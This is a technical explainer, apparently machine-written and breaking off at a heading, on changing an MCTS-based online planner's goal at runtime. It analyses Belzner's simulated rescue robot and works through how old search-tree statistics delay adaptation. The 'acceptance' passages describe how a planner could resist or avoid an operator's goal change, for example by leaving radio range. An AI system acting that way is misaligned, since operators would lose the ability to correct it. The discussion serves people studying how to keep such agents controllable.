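# Changing an online planner's goal while it runs

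## What an online planner is and where its goal is stored

An online planner is a program that decides what to do one step at a time. It simulates possible futures from its current situation, scores them against a goal, carries out the action that scored best, observes the result and plans again. Online planners play board games, control robots and route delivery vehicles. Their goal is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, higher for better outcomes.

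People sometimes need to replace that goal while the program is running. For example, the operator of a rescue robot that has been putting out fires may decide that it should now carry casualties to safety. Even though an online planner works out every action afresh, how far it pursues the new goal from the next action onwards depends on what else in the program still reflects the old goal. It also depends on whether the planner can predict this runtime goal change, because a planner that scores futures by its old goal may give a higher score to a future in which the change never happens. Both factors matter to anyone who means to keep control of an agent by changing its goal.

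### The planning loop

In *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems in Discrete and Continuous Domains*, Belzner (2016) reduces online planning to three instructions that repeat while the system runs: observe the state, plan an action, and execute it. In the full design, the agent and the planner are separate components that run at the same time. The agent keeps passing its latest observation to the planner, which keeps running simulations and adjusting a strategy. The strategy gives each available action a probability in each state. When an action is due, the agent draws one from the strategy and executes it.

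The planner needs a simulation model, which takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. Belzner's model is a probability distribution over next states and contains no goal, so changing the goal can take little work. For example, knowledge of how fire spreads is as useful for carrying people out of a building as for putting the fire out.

The alternative to planning online is to settle the behaviour in advance. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, distinguish a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, from a policy, which gives an action for each situation the robot may meet. With either one, the robot only looks up its next action. Replacing the reward function after the policy is finished doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the robot still follows the policy computed from the old one. The policy has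 to be computed again, and computing a whole policy is often infeasible for large problems.

Many robots compromise by following a fixed sequence and computing a new one when an observation does not match what the plan predicted. Such a robot may not react to a new goal, because changing the goal does not produce an unexpected observation. Its designer has to make a goal change a separate trigger for replanning.

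Belzner writes the decision problem as a mapping,

$$\mathcal{M} \times \mathcal{G} \rightarrow \mathcal{P}$$

from models $\mathcal{M}$ and goals $\mathcal{G}$ to policies $\mathcal{P}$. The same model with a different goal can yield a different policy, and Belzner infers that changing the goal at runtime should change the behaviour accordingly, provided that the system solves the problem in a sensible way. A lot hangs on that proviso. A few pages later the mapping has grown to

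$$\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{M} \times \mathcal{G} \times \mathcal{P} \rightarrow \mathcal{P}$$

The planner now also takes the current state $\mathcal{S}$ and an existing policy, which it refines rather than starting from scratch. That policy was developed under the old goal, so replacing $\mathcal{G}$ no longer updates every part of the input that depends on the goal.

### Monte Carlo Tree Search on two actions

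Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a widely used method for the planning step. It runs many simulations, stores their results in a tree of states and actions, and uses those results to guide later simulations. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to two 2006 papers on computer Go. Combined with deep learning, MCTS later became the core of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program.

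For example, a robot might be at a fork where the left corridor leads to a casualty and the right one to a fire. Its goal is to bring the casualty outside, so a simulated run scores 1 if the casualty is outside at the end and 0 otherwise. Each simulated run has four phases.

1. Selection. Starting from the current state (the root of the tree), the program picks actions by a fixed rule until it reaches a state with an action that it has not yet tried.
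2. Expansion. It tries such an action and adds the resulting state to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation. From the new node it plays on, usually with random actions, until the run ends or reaches a set depth, and the reward function supplies the score.
4. Backup, also called backpropagation. The program passes the score back along the path to the root and updates the statistics of every node on the way.

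The usual selection rule is UCB1. Applied throughout a tree it goes by the name UCT. In each state that a run passes through, the program first tries every action once. After that it works out a UCB1 value for each action $a$ and selects the action with the highest:

$$\text{UCB1}_a = \bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average score of all runs so far that took action $a$ in this state, $N$ is the number of visits to the state, $N_a$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried. It grows slowly while an action goes untried and shrinks when the program tries it. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus. According to Świechowski and colleagues, the usual first choice is $\sqrt{2}$, assuming the averages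 lie between 0 and 1.

The first five runs at the fork might go as follows, with $C = \sqrt{2}$.

| Run | UCB1, left | UCB1, right | Action tried | Score of run | Average, left | Average, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | left | 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | – | untried | right | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.18 | left | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.48 | left | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
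| 5 | 1.63 | 1.67 | right | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

In run 3, the rule selects left and the program adds a node for a further step down the left corridor. The random continuation fails to get the casualty out, so the run scores 0 and the average for left falls from 1 to 0.5. In run 5, the rule selects right, although right has never scored, because its bonus now outweighs left's higher average score. When the time is up, the robot takes the action with the highest average, which is left.

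Five runs are far too few in practice. The search budget, meaning the number of simulations or the time allowed before each action, varies widely; agents in one video-game competition have 40 milliseconds a move. MCTS is an "anytime" method, so a user can stop it at any point and take the best action found so far. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) restates the standard guarantee that, under mild assumptions, MCTS converges to the best action at the root as the number of simulations grows. An operator can't use this guarantee to predict how good the next action will be after a goal change, because it applies only in the limit.

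### Five places where a goal can sit

Suppose the operator gives the robot at the fork a new goal, under which a run scores 1 if the fire is out at the end and 0 otherwise. A planner can store its goal in the reward function it calls in simulation, the statistics of its search tree, learned value estimates or action preferences, hand-written rules that restrict the search, and its horizon and discount factor. Replacing the reward function doesn't change the other four.

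Belzner's planner holds a reference to a reward function and calls that function on the starting state and after every simulated step. The score of a run is

$$r = \sum_{k=0}^{h} \gamma^{t_k} R(s_k)$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $s_k$ is the state after $k$ simulated steps, $t_k$ is the simulated time that has passed by then, $h$ is the horizon (how many steps ahead the planner simulates), and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the operator points the reference at a different function, every later call uses the new $R$. Planners that work with logical goals instead of rewards have the same separation. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, define a planning task as four components: a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. An operator can exchange the goal and leave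 the rest alone.

The search tree is harder to deal with. After the five runs above, it holds an average of 0.67 for left and 0 for right. Those numbers came from the casualty goal, and the new reward function does not rescore them. New results can only dilute them. If an action has an average $\bar{x}$ from $n$ runs, one more run with score $r$ changes the average to

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} + \frac{r - \bar{x}}{n+1}$$

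so after a thousand runs a single new result moves the average by at most about a thousandth of the reward range. Old statistics survive only where the program keeps its tree from one action to the next, and many programs have good reason to do so. Świechowski and colleagues explain that after a real move the program can discard everything except the part of the tree below the state it has reached. While the goal stays the same, the part it keeps is a free head start. Belzner's rescue robot, whose goal changed at step 40 of a run, likewise carried information over from earlier planning steps.

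Clearing the tree may still not be enough. One common addition to MCTS, the history heuristic, keeps a global table of how well each action has done on average, regardless of the state, and uses it to bias the simulations. If a program clears its tree but not this table, scores from the old goal will still bias its simulations.

Learned components persist across runs. In neural versions of MCTS, which *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews, an evaluation phase estimates the value of each new node, where plain MCTS would play on at random. Other planners start from a learned policy, which *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) calls the blueprint, and use it to select which actions the search tries as it moves down the tree. If these components were trained on the old reward function, the value estimates predict the old reward and the blueprint favours actions that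 used to earn it. A larger search budget should be able to correct for a misleading blueprint, because the simulations it misdirects are still scored by the new goal, but not for misleading value estimates, because extra simulations add more of the same error to the averages.

Some planners also assign a value to what happens after the last simulated step. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes planners that look only a short way ahead and use a terminal reward function to approximate the long-term consequences. If an operator replaces the step-by-step reward but overlooks the terminal one, the planner will score the simulated steps by the new goal and everything after them by the old one.

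Hand-written rules restrict which actions the search considers. Programmers write them because the number of possible action sequences grows so fast that an unrestricted search wastes most of its budget. Świechowski and colleagues describe several kinds, including rules that prune poor moves and "options", which are ready-made routines for reaching a subgoal. Belzner developed a small programming language for such restrictions. But which moves are poor depends on the goal. If a programmer has ruled out the right-hand corridor because no casualty is ever there, the robot at the fork cannot reach the fire, no matter how the operator scores the fire or how long the robot plans.

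Rules can carry safety limits too, which makes it risky to delete them wholesale when the goal changes. Wertheim and Brafman note that programmers specify strategies ahead of time either to ensure safety or simply for efficiency. Belzner's design can put danger inside the reward function, as low values for hazardous states, and there a replacement removes the old safety terms along with the old goal unless the operator copies them across. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) keeps them apart. Its planner collects rewards along a path under the condition

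$$\Pr[C(\mathcal{P}, \xi) > B] \leq P_f$$

that is, the probability that the random cost $C$ of the path $\mathcal{P}$ exceeds the budget $B$ must not exceed a fixed level $P_f$ (the symbol $\xi$ stands for the random element). Ordinary UCT does not suit this problem, because an action with a high reward may also make a breach more likely. The limit does not depend on the rewards, so someone can exchange the rewards and keep the limit.

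The horizon and the discount factor determine which rewards matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that lies twenty steps away is worth about 12 now, less than an immediate reward of 15. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth about 82. A reward beyond the horizon is worth nothing. If a planner looks twenty steps ahead and the new target is thirty steps away, every simulated run scores 0 and the search has no basis for choosing between actions. The exploration constant $C$ also depends on the goal, since $\sqrt{2}$ is a sensible size only for averages between 0 and 1. Belzner, whose robot earned 100 for each casualty in safety, used a constant of 20 in a slightly different form of the rule. If the scale of the rewards changes but the constant stays the same, the planner either stops exploring or does little but explore.

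### Who changes the goal

Replacing a goal, as an operator does, differs from two similar cases. The first is a queue of goals. A delivery robot with a list of parcels receives new goals all day, but it finishes each one before starting the next, so no goal is replaced partway through.

The other is goal reasoning, in which the agent picks its own next goal. Wertheim and Brafman describe a component that uses the situation, the history and the overall task to divide the task into smaller goals, choose one to pursue, and decide when to abandon it for another. Such an agent often changes goals, but always to carry out the same task, which somebody else set. A planner does not need goal reasoning for an operator to replace its goal. ROSPlan, an influential planning system for robots, does not support goal reasoning, but it lets human users and other programs change its goals through an interface.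 The CLIPS Executive, another robot system in the survey, does support it. It keeps a tree of goals, and a rule engine moves each one through formulation, selection, execution, evaluation and retraction. If an operator overwrites only the currently selected goal in a system like that, the rules may soon select the old one again, because the goals above it in the tree have not changed.

How the planner learns of the change also matters. In a told change, someone gives it the new goal. In a discovered change, the rewards start to differ, and the planner has to infer from them that something has changed.

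### What "robust" means

Belzner concludes from the rescue-robot experiment that the design provides "a robust system adaptation mechanism for runtime goal respecifications". "Robust" can refer to four properties here. The first is recovery, which means that the planner performs well again by the standard of the new goal. The second is speed of recovery, measured in actions or seconds. The third is keeping its safety limits throughout the change. The fourth is acceptance, which means that the planner doesn't resist the goal change, bring it about, or damage the means of making it.

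None of these guarantees the others. For example, a robot can switch to the new goal within one action and still drive through a fire on the way, if the penalty for entering fire was part of the reward function the operator just replaced.

Acceptance is the least familiar of the four. A plain MCTS planner usually has most of it by default, because its simulation model predicts fires and corridors but not operators. No simulated run contains a goal change, so no action can score well for preventing or causing one. But the robot may still drive out of radio range, where no new goal can reach it, because nothing in its reward function concerns the radio. Once the simulations include a goal change as a possible future event, actions that avoid it can score higher.

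Research on "robust MCTS" deals with a different problem, namely errors in the simulation model. *Online Robust Planning Under Model Uncertainty* gives the motive: developers often learn the model from limited data, and its errors can degrade performance or lead to unsafe behaviour. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, therefore plan for the worst case. Around the assumed model they draw a set of alternatives within a fixed distance of it, and they value each action by

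$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = R^{\text{rob}}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\sigma_{\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}(\tilde{V})$$

where $R^{\text{rob}}_{s,a}$ is the lowest expected reward that the set allows and $\sigma_{\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}(\tilde{V})$ is the lowest expected value of the next state over all transition probabilities in the set. They prove that the error of the value estimate at the root shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, as fast as in ordinary MCTS.

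Including alternative rewards in the set does not help much with a change of goal. In the fork example, suppose the set contains both goals, one under which left is worth 1 and right 0, and one under which the values are reversed. The worst case for either corridor is then 0. If the robot could also wait, for a reward of 0.1 under both goals, it would wait. Planning for the worst case produces one cautious behaviour for the whole set of goals, whereas an operator who changes the goal wants the robot to drop one and pursue the other.

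The experiments by Dam and colleagues vary only the transition probabilities. In Frozen Lake, a test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal, the planners assumed a slip probability of 0.3 when the true value was 0.1. The best variant succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts and the standard planner in 15 per cent. When the assumed value was correct, the same variant succeeded in 32 per cent and the standard planner in 10 per cent, so a good part of the advantage seems to come from cautious play rather than from handling the wrong probability.

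*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) tested its own planner, CAR-MCTS, on a larger version of the same problem, with 20 simulations per decision and a horizon of three steps. CAR-MCTS's performance stayed comparatively stable as the assumed slipperiness moved away from the true value, while another robust planner, RSS, had no consistent advantage over the ordinary planner. In each condition, the experimenters chose the smallest set that contained the true transition model, which requires knowledge that nobody has in deployment.

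## The rescue robot whose goal was replaced at step 40

The claim that online planning adapts robustly to a new goal rests on experiments with one simulated rescue robot. *OnPlan* (Belzner, Hennicker and Wirsing, 2016) introduced the planning framework used in these experiments, and Belzner's thesis describes them in detail. In one experiment, the robot earns reward until step 40 for keeping fires down, and from then on for bringing casualties to safety.

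Tests that changed a system's goal while it ran were rare. According to *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017), most studies of self-adaptive systems dealt with changes in the environment or in the system's tasks, and only a few with changes in what people require of the system. Wirsing, Belzner and Hennicker's slides for a talk on OnPlan, *A Framework for Simulation-Based Online Planning* (2016), list both new requirements and environmental conditions as things an autonomous system has to adapt to while it runs.

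### The accident site

The site is a random network of 20 positions, each linked to six or seven others on average. Three positions have an ambulance and never catch fire. At the start, 10 of the other 17 positions are burning, and 10 casualties are scattered across those 17. Fires start and go out at random, with probabilities that depend on how many neighbouring positions are burning.

The robot can do nothing, move to a neighbouring position that is not on fire, put out a fire at a neighbouring position, pick up a casualty, or put one down. It can carry two casualties. Each action takes one time step and fails with a probability of up to 5 per cent, which varies from run to run. An action can have as many as $2 \cdot 2^{17}$ outcomes, or about 262,000, because it either works or fails and each of the 17 unprotected positions ends up burning or not. There are more than $10^{19}$ possible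 states, so the planner can sample only a tiny part of what might happen.

A run lasts 80 actions, and the planner has 0.2 seconds to plan before each one. It looks 20 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 and reuses information from earlier planning steps. Wirsing and colleagues note that the simulation model matches the simulated site perfectly, so model errors do not affect the goal-change result.

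In the baseline test, the robot has the same goal throughout:

$$R(s) = 100 \cdot (\text{number of casualties at an ambulance in state } s)$$

This reward comes at every step that a casualty spends in safety, so early deliveries are worth more. Within the 20-step horizon, a simulated run that delivers one casualty with its third action scores about 620, while one that does so with its twelfth scores about 173. A casualty aboard the robot has no position in the model and adds no reward until the robot puts it down beside an ambulance. The robot carried casualties to the ambulances using only this reward function and the simulation model, although nobody had programmed a rescue procedure.

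### Replacing the reward function

Until step 40 of the goal-change test, Belzner gave the robot a reward for keeping the number of fires low, and after that the rescue reward. Only the planner's reference to its reward function changed in the running program.

The test applies Belzner's argument that a new goal should produce new behaviour even when the robot's observations, actions and knowledge of the site stay the same. Whether the new behaviour is good depends on how well the planner solves the new problem in 0.2 seconds per action, which only an experiment can show.

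The new goal affects the planner through the scores of its simulated runs. Suppose that at step 40 the robot is standing beside a casualty, one move away from an ambulance. Until now, a simulated run of "pick up, move, put down" scored nothing for the delivery, because the reward function counted fires. The same run now scores about 620, which raises the average for picking up the casualty. The selection rule then chooses that branch in more simulations, without any separate signal to the planner that its goal has changed.

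The robot changed its behaviour after its goal was replaced at step 40. Before then, the share of casualties in burning positions fell. Afterwards, the robot took casualties to the ambulances. Belzner concludes that the framework reacts "adequately" to the new goal.

It is harder to judge how well the robot reacted. The plots for this robot and for the baseline, which had the rescue goal from the start, both show the share of casualties in safety and the share in burning positions over 80 steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. But the final values are not comparable, because the baseline robot had 80 actions for rescuing people and the other robot had 40. Picking up and putting down ten casualties takes 20 actions. Because the robot can carry only two at a time, it also needs at least five moves to an ambulance and four moves back. That makes 29 actions even if the casualties lie in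 pairs right next to the ambulances and nothing fails. Since they are scattered, 40 actions may well be too few, and a robot that switched goals perfectly at step 40 could still finish behind the baseline.

Comparing the last 40 steps of the goal-change run with the first 40 steps of the baseline is fairer, but the starting conditions still differ. After 40 steps of fighting fires, the robot probably begins its rescue work with fewer fires on the site, and therefore fewer blocked routes, than the baseline robot faced.

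It is also unclear what the old goal was. Belzner's thesis describes it as a low number of fires, whereas Wirsing and colleagues describe it as a reward for casualties who are not in a fire. If the reward counted fires, ambulances were irrelevant until step 40. But if it counted casualties who were not in a fire, taking them to an ambulance was already a good strategy, because an ambulance position can never burn. In that case, the old and new goals overlap, and the robot had less of its behaviour to change.

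The number of burning positions would help to show whether the robot gave up firefighting after the switch. Wirsing and colleagues include it among their measurements, but the thesis does not plot it. Neither account gives the size of the old reward, which affects how large old scores in the search tree could be relative to new ones.

### Falls and fires that the planner did not simulate

A companion test kept the rescue goal and disturbed the site instead. Every 20 steps, the robot dropped any casualties it was carrying, and new fires broke out until 10 positions were burning. The planner's simulations did not include these events, but Belzner found that they only marginally impaired the rescue work.

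Wirsing and colleagues file this test under "Robustness" and the goal change under "Flexibility". The distinction is useful because success in one test is weak evidence of success in the other. The falls are a mild disturbance. They happen three times before the run ends, and each time at most two casualties land where the robot is, so picking them up again takes at most two actions if nothing fails. The new fires may do more harm by blocking routes.

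More importantly, the planner observes the disturbance. The next state it receives has casualties on the ground and fires in new places, and it plans from there with a goal that is still correct. After a goal change, the stored scores are outdated, and the next observation does not correct them. One version of the planner discards its old scores and starts a new tree whenever it observes a state that the old tree does not contain. Many disturbances trigger this, but a goal change by itself does not.

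### A program that restricts the search

Belzner repeated all three tests with Monte Carlo Action Programming (MCAP), the language mentioned earlier for restricting the search. A programmer sketches the desired behaviour and leaves some choices open for MCTS to make. Whenever the search adds a state to the tree, an interpreter works out which actions the program allows there, and only those actions become branches. The random continuations beyond the tree also follow the program.

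The program for the rescue robot checks these rules in order:

1. If the robot is at an ambulance and is carrying casualties, put one down.
2. Otherwise, if it is at a position without an ambulance and there are casualties there, pick one up.
3. Otherwise, choose any available action.

The search still decides where the robot goes, whom it picks up first and which fires it puts out. (As printed, the pick-up rule does not check whether the robot has room. A full robot beside a third casualty would be stuck, so the program that ran presumably included a check.)

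With a constant rescue goal, the MCAP planner brought more casualties to safety than plain MCTS and left fewer in burning positions. Its value estimates also settled sooner, as further simulations began to improve them less after about 15 steps, compared with about 45 for plain MCTS. Belzner's explanation is that plain MCTS, whose search is unrestricted, devotes too much effort to low-reward options.

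In the goal-change test, both planners earned reward only for keeping casualties out of fires until step 40, and then only for casualties in safety. The MCAP planner again did better, which Belzner attributes to its reacting more effectively to the change. Belzner (2017), in *Monte Carlo Action Programming*, reports the same outcome from a different set-up, with the change at step 25. The three goal-change tests compare as follows.

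| | OnPlan, change at step 40 | MCAP, change at step 40 | MCAP, change at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning per action | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 1,000 simulations |
| Horizon | 20 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Old reward | few fires, or casualties not in a fire | casualties not in a fire | casualties not in a fire |
| New reward | 100 per casualty in safety | number of casualties in safety | number of casualties in safety, plus 0.1 for each one not in a fire |
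| Value of a state in the tree | average score of past runs | average score of past runs | current reward plus value of the best action |

The MCAP result is more convincing because it appears with both search budgets, both horizons and both ways of updating the tree. But the version with the change at step 25 is an easier test of goal replacement, because the new reward function greatly reduces the old goal's weight without removing it. Ten casualties outside the flames together earn 1 point, roughly what a single casualty in safety earns. An operator would probably want to keep some reward for keeping people out of the flames, but this means that the planner never had to abandon the old goal completely.

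A more basic weakness of the comparison between MCAP and plain MCTS is that MCAP was already ahead when the goal stayed the same, so its lead after the change may just be its usual lead. Showing that MCAP *adapts* better would require comparing how much each planner lost relative to its own performance under a constant goal, which Belzner does not do.

### Why the program favours the rescue goal

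The program's rules on picking up and putting down casualties make up most of a rescue procedure, though Belzner does not discuss how the rules relate to the two goals. When the robot is given the rescue goal at step 40, plain MCTS has to find out by simulation that picking up a casualty is now worthwhile, whereas the rules allow the MCAP robot no other action when it is beside one.

Even before step 40, when the robot's goal was only to keep casualties out of fires, the program forced it to pick up the casualties it came across and put them down whenever it reached an ambulance. It may therefore have reached step 40 with some casualties aboard and others already in safety, and the new reward function would have given it immediate reward for those in safety. Some of the apparently fast recovery could be work the program had already made the robot do.

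Now suppose the operator makes the opposite change, from rescuing casualties to keeping the number of fires low, and leaves the program as it is. The robot reaches a position with two casualties, next to a fire that is about to spread. Under the new goal, the best action is probably to put the fire out. But the program only allows the robot to pick up the casualties, one after the other, which takes two steps. If its route later passes through an ambulance position, it has to use two more actions to put them down. As with the forbidden corridor at the fork, a larger search budget would not help.

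The robot would still fight fires wherever no casualties were lying, and it could plan routes that avoid them. But plain MCTS doesn't have this handicap, so it might well recover better than MCAP after this change. If the new goal were to keep casualties out of fires, the rules would do less harm, because picking up a casualty takes them out of reach of the flames. Belzner tested only changes towards the rescue goal, so the results can't show how much of MCAP's advantage depends on the direction of the change. They do suggest that an operator who replaces such a planner's reward function should check whether the program still suits the new goal.

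### Recovery, safety and acceptance

The OnPlan test gives limited support to the claim of recovery. One planner, on one kind of site, began doing useful work toward a new goal without any change to its model or search. Old statistics in the tree did not prevent this, but we don't know whether they slowed it down, because Belzner did not run a second planner that started with an empty tree at step 40. The curves are also averages over many runs, so it would be hard to spot a minority in which the robot switched slowly.

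There is no figure for the speed of recovery either. Belzner does have a measure of how settled the planner's estimates are, the normalised coefficient of variation,

$$\frac{s_a / \bar{r}}{\sqrt{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the simulated runs for an action, $s_a$ is their standard deviation and $n_a$ is their number. With a constant rescue goal, this value fell for about 20 steps and then levelled off near the noise inherent in the site. It would be tempting to use it as a recovery clock. However, a tree full of consistent scores from the old goal also has a low value, so the planner could look settled while its estimates were wrong. A better measure would be the number of actions until the robot gains reward as fast as a planner restarted at the moment of the change.

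Belzner later co-authored a more cautious account. Gabor, Belzner and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing for the Unexpected*, point out that an online planner may need time to find good plans after a sudden change in its environment or objective, and that its plans may be unsuitable in the meantime. Faster replanning shortens this period but cannot prevent the immediate impact. They therefore want the planner to keep alternatives ready, which works for what they call a "reasonable" change:

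$$|\{p \in P : |f(p,e) - f(p,c(e))| > \varepsilon\}| \ll |P|$$

Here $P$ is the set of all plans, $f(p,e)$ is the score of plan $p$ in environment $e$, $c(e)$ is the environment after the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters. In words, the change alters the scores of only a small fraction of the plans, so a good alternative found before the change is probably still good after it.

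Gabor and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated factory with 25 work stations. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and recombines the better ones, searched for the shortest route for a workpiece through five processing tasks. Halfway through the search, a different set of stations became unavailable. Performance dropped much less on average when the algorithm deliberately kept its population diverse.

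A broken work station affects only the routes that pass through it, but replacing a firefighting goal with a rescue goal changes the score of nearly every plan in which the robot does anything useful. If we apply the definition to goals, this change is far from "reasonable", and a reserve of good firefighting plans offers much less protection. The rescue experiment is in this respect a harder test than the factory, so it is especially unfortunate that nobody measured the drop.

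The ban on entering burning positions stayed in force throughout the change because it is part of the definition of the robot's actions. But the protection of casualties from fire depended on the old reward function, and in the OnPlan version the new reward function has no penalty for leaving someone in a fire. Burning also has no lasting effect in the model, so a casualty at an ambulance earns the robot the same 100 per step after 20 steps in a fire as after none. The robot therefore has no reason to reach people in fires first, though it still has a reason to put out fires that block its way.

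These tests did not show whether the robot would accept a goal change it could foresee, because none of its simulated futures included the change. From step 21 onwards, its simulations reached past step 40, but they scored those later steps by the old goal. The same kind of planner did take another scheduled event into account. Belzner gave it the experiment's end point, 80 steps, and its expected reward began to fall at step 60, when the end came within its planning horizon.

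### The limitations that Belzner lists

Belzner's thesis ends with general limitations of simulation-based planning, all of which are relevant to changing goals. One is that results are approximate and come without guarantees. The thesis proposes putting a formally verified component above the planner, which handles critical situations and hands control to the planner only when it is safe. Limits placed in that component would still apply after the reward function was replaced.

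Another limitation is the finite horizon. Belzner suggests learning a value function to estimate the reward still to come after the last simulated step. The OnPlan robot had no such learned component, which made its goal easier to replace. With a learned value function, changing one reference would no longer be enough to replace the goal.

The remaining limitation is abstraction, the choice of which details the planner's description of the world includes. Belzner notes that the best level of detail can change with the goal. The rescue robot avoided this problem because its state recorded both fires and casualties from the start. If its designers had built it only for firefighting and left casualties out of the state, replacing the reward function at step 40 would not have worked, because a reward function can only use what the state records.

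## Search trees and value estimates left over from the old goal

The rescue experiments do not show how much the scores from the old goal slowed the robot down, but a calculation can show how large the effect may be. With ordinary numbers, a planner that keeps its search tree after a goal change runs several hundred simulations before it first tries the action that is now best. A learned value estimate can delay the planner even longer.

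### Why planners keep their trees

While the goal stays the same, a planner can reuse the part of the tree below the chosen action in its next search. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026) keeps this subtree as a "warm start" so that the next search can look further ahead instead of trying the nearest actions again.

Keeping the tree is especially attractive when time is short. The planner in *Real-Time Monte Carlo Tree Search in Ms Pac-Man* (Pepels, Winands and Lanctot, 2014) had 40 milliseconds per decision and reused its tree for several moves. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, Sironi and colleagues, 2024) tested tree reuse on sixty video games with the same time limit. Before each new search, the planner multiplies every total score and visit count in the old tree by a decay factor between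 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps everything, while 0 erases the statistics but keeps the nodes. Without reuse the planner won 30.0 per cent of its games, and it won significantly more with factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The decay reduces the weight of old results because many of the games involve chance, so some of those results concern states that never came about.

How much old material a planner carries along depends on how the search distributes its simulations. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, work out the size of a reused tree for a search that spreads evenly over all actions. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and the planner runs $B$ simulations per decision, the tree approaches a size of

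$$B\,\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

With four actions, old simulations therefore amount to only a third of a new budget. But MCTS runs more simulations on actions that score well. If 80 per cent of the simulations lie below the action the robot takes each time, the same sum comes to $B(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = 5B$, and four fifths of the simulations in the tree are old.

### A goal change with 1,000 old simulations

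Suppose a planner has run 1,000 simulations for its old goal. It tried action A 800 times, averaging a score of 0.8, and action B 200 times, averaging 0.4. The operator then switches to a new goal, under which A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation of an action now returns exactly its new value, and the robot stays in the same state, so the root of the tree doesn't change.

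The planner uses UCB1 in the form that Belzner gives for MCAP, with a constant of 1 in front of $\sqrt{2\ln N/N_a}$. This is the same as $C = \sqrt{2}$ in the fork example. At the moment of the change, A has a UCB1 value of 0.931 and B has 0.663, so the planner simulates A. The result is 0.2, which hardly moves an average of 800 scores, and the planner simulates A again. After $k$ such simulations, it finally tries B if

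$$\frac{640 + 0.2k}{800 + k} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1000+k)}{800+k}} < 0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1000+k)}{200}}$$

where 640 is the total of A's old scores. At $k = 514$ the left side is still larger, 0.6709 against 0.6706. At $k = 515$ the right side is larger by less than 0.0001, and the next simulation goes to B.

From then on, every simulation goes to B, because each score of 0.9 raises B's average by more than its exploration bonus shrinks. B has the higher average after 614 simulations in total and becomes the most visited action after 1,631. A planner with an empty tree tries each action once, gets scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and simulates B again. B has the higher average after two simulations and the most visits after three.

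The difference between 614 and 1,631 matters because programs choose their real action in different ways. The planner of Soemers and colleagues takes the action with the highest average, while the sample program supplied with their test games takes the most visited one, as AlphaZero usually does. With 1,000 simulations before the next action, a planner using averages would choose B and one using visit counts would choose A. With 100 simulations, both would choose A.

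The delay grows faster than the old tree does. With ten times as many old simulations and the same averages, the planner needs about 10,000 new simulations before it tries B, nearly twenty times as many as with the smaller tree. This happens because the exploration bonus that brings the planner back to B is smaller when B already has many visits.

The delay can also affect safety. Suppose A has become dangerous and the operator gives it a score of −10. This large penalty lowers A's average quickly, and the planner tries B after 21 simulations. But A keeps the higher average until simulation 87, so a planner that must act before then may still choose the dangerous action. Removing A from the list of permitted actions prevents this immediately, whatever the tree contains.

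### Averages and Bellman backups

These delays come from averaging, which gives every old score the same weight as a new one. MCAP, the rescue planner with a restricted search, updates its tree with a Bellman backup instead. This method recalculates the value of a state from its current reward and the current values of the actions available there:

$$q(a) = \sum_{s'} \frac{N_{s'}}{N_a}\, v(s'), \qquad v(s) = R(s) + \max_a q(a)$$

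Here $q(a)$ is the value of an action, $v(s)$ is the value of a state, and $N_{s'}/N_a$ is the share of the simulations of action $a$ that led to state $s'$. If the operator has replaced $R$, the next update of a state uses the new reward in place of the old one.

In the example, suppose A and B each lead to a single state with no further choices. One simulation lowers A's value from 0.8 to 0.2, below B's old value of 0.4. The next simulation goes to B and raises its value to 0.9. However, the visit counts still include visits made under the old goal, so B doesn't become the most visited action until simulation 603. This delay would not affect MCAP, which chooses its real actions by value.

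A Bellman backup is less effective when there are more choices after A. Suppose A leads to a state with ten actions, all worth 0.8 under the old goal and 0.2 under the new one. The planner simulates one of them and corrects its value to 0.2. But the state takes the value of its best action, and the other nine are still valued at 0.8, so A keeps its high value until the planner has tried all ten. With more levels of choices, the number of outdated values to correct can grow very quickly. An outdated value that is too low causes less trouble once the planner reaches it, because a single good result can raise the values all the way back to the root.

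Old scores may have had little effect in Belzner's experiments. MCAP starts a new tree whenever the old one lacks the state the robot observes. This probably happened often, since there were up to 262,000 possible outcomes per action and only 1,000 simulations.

### A value estimate trained on the old goal

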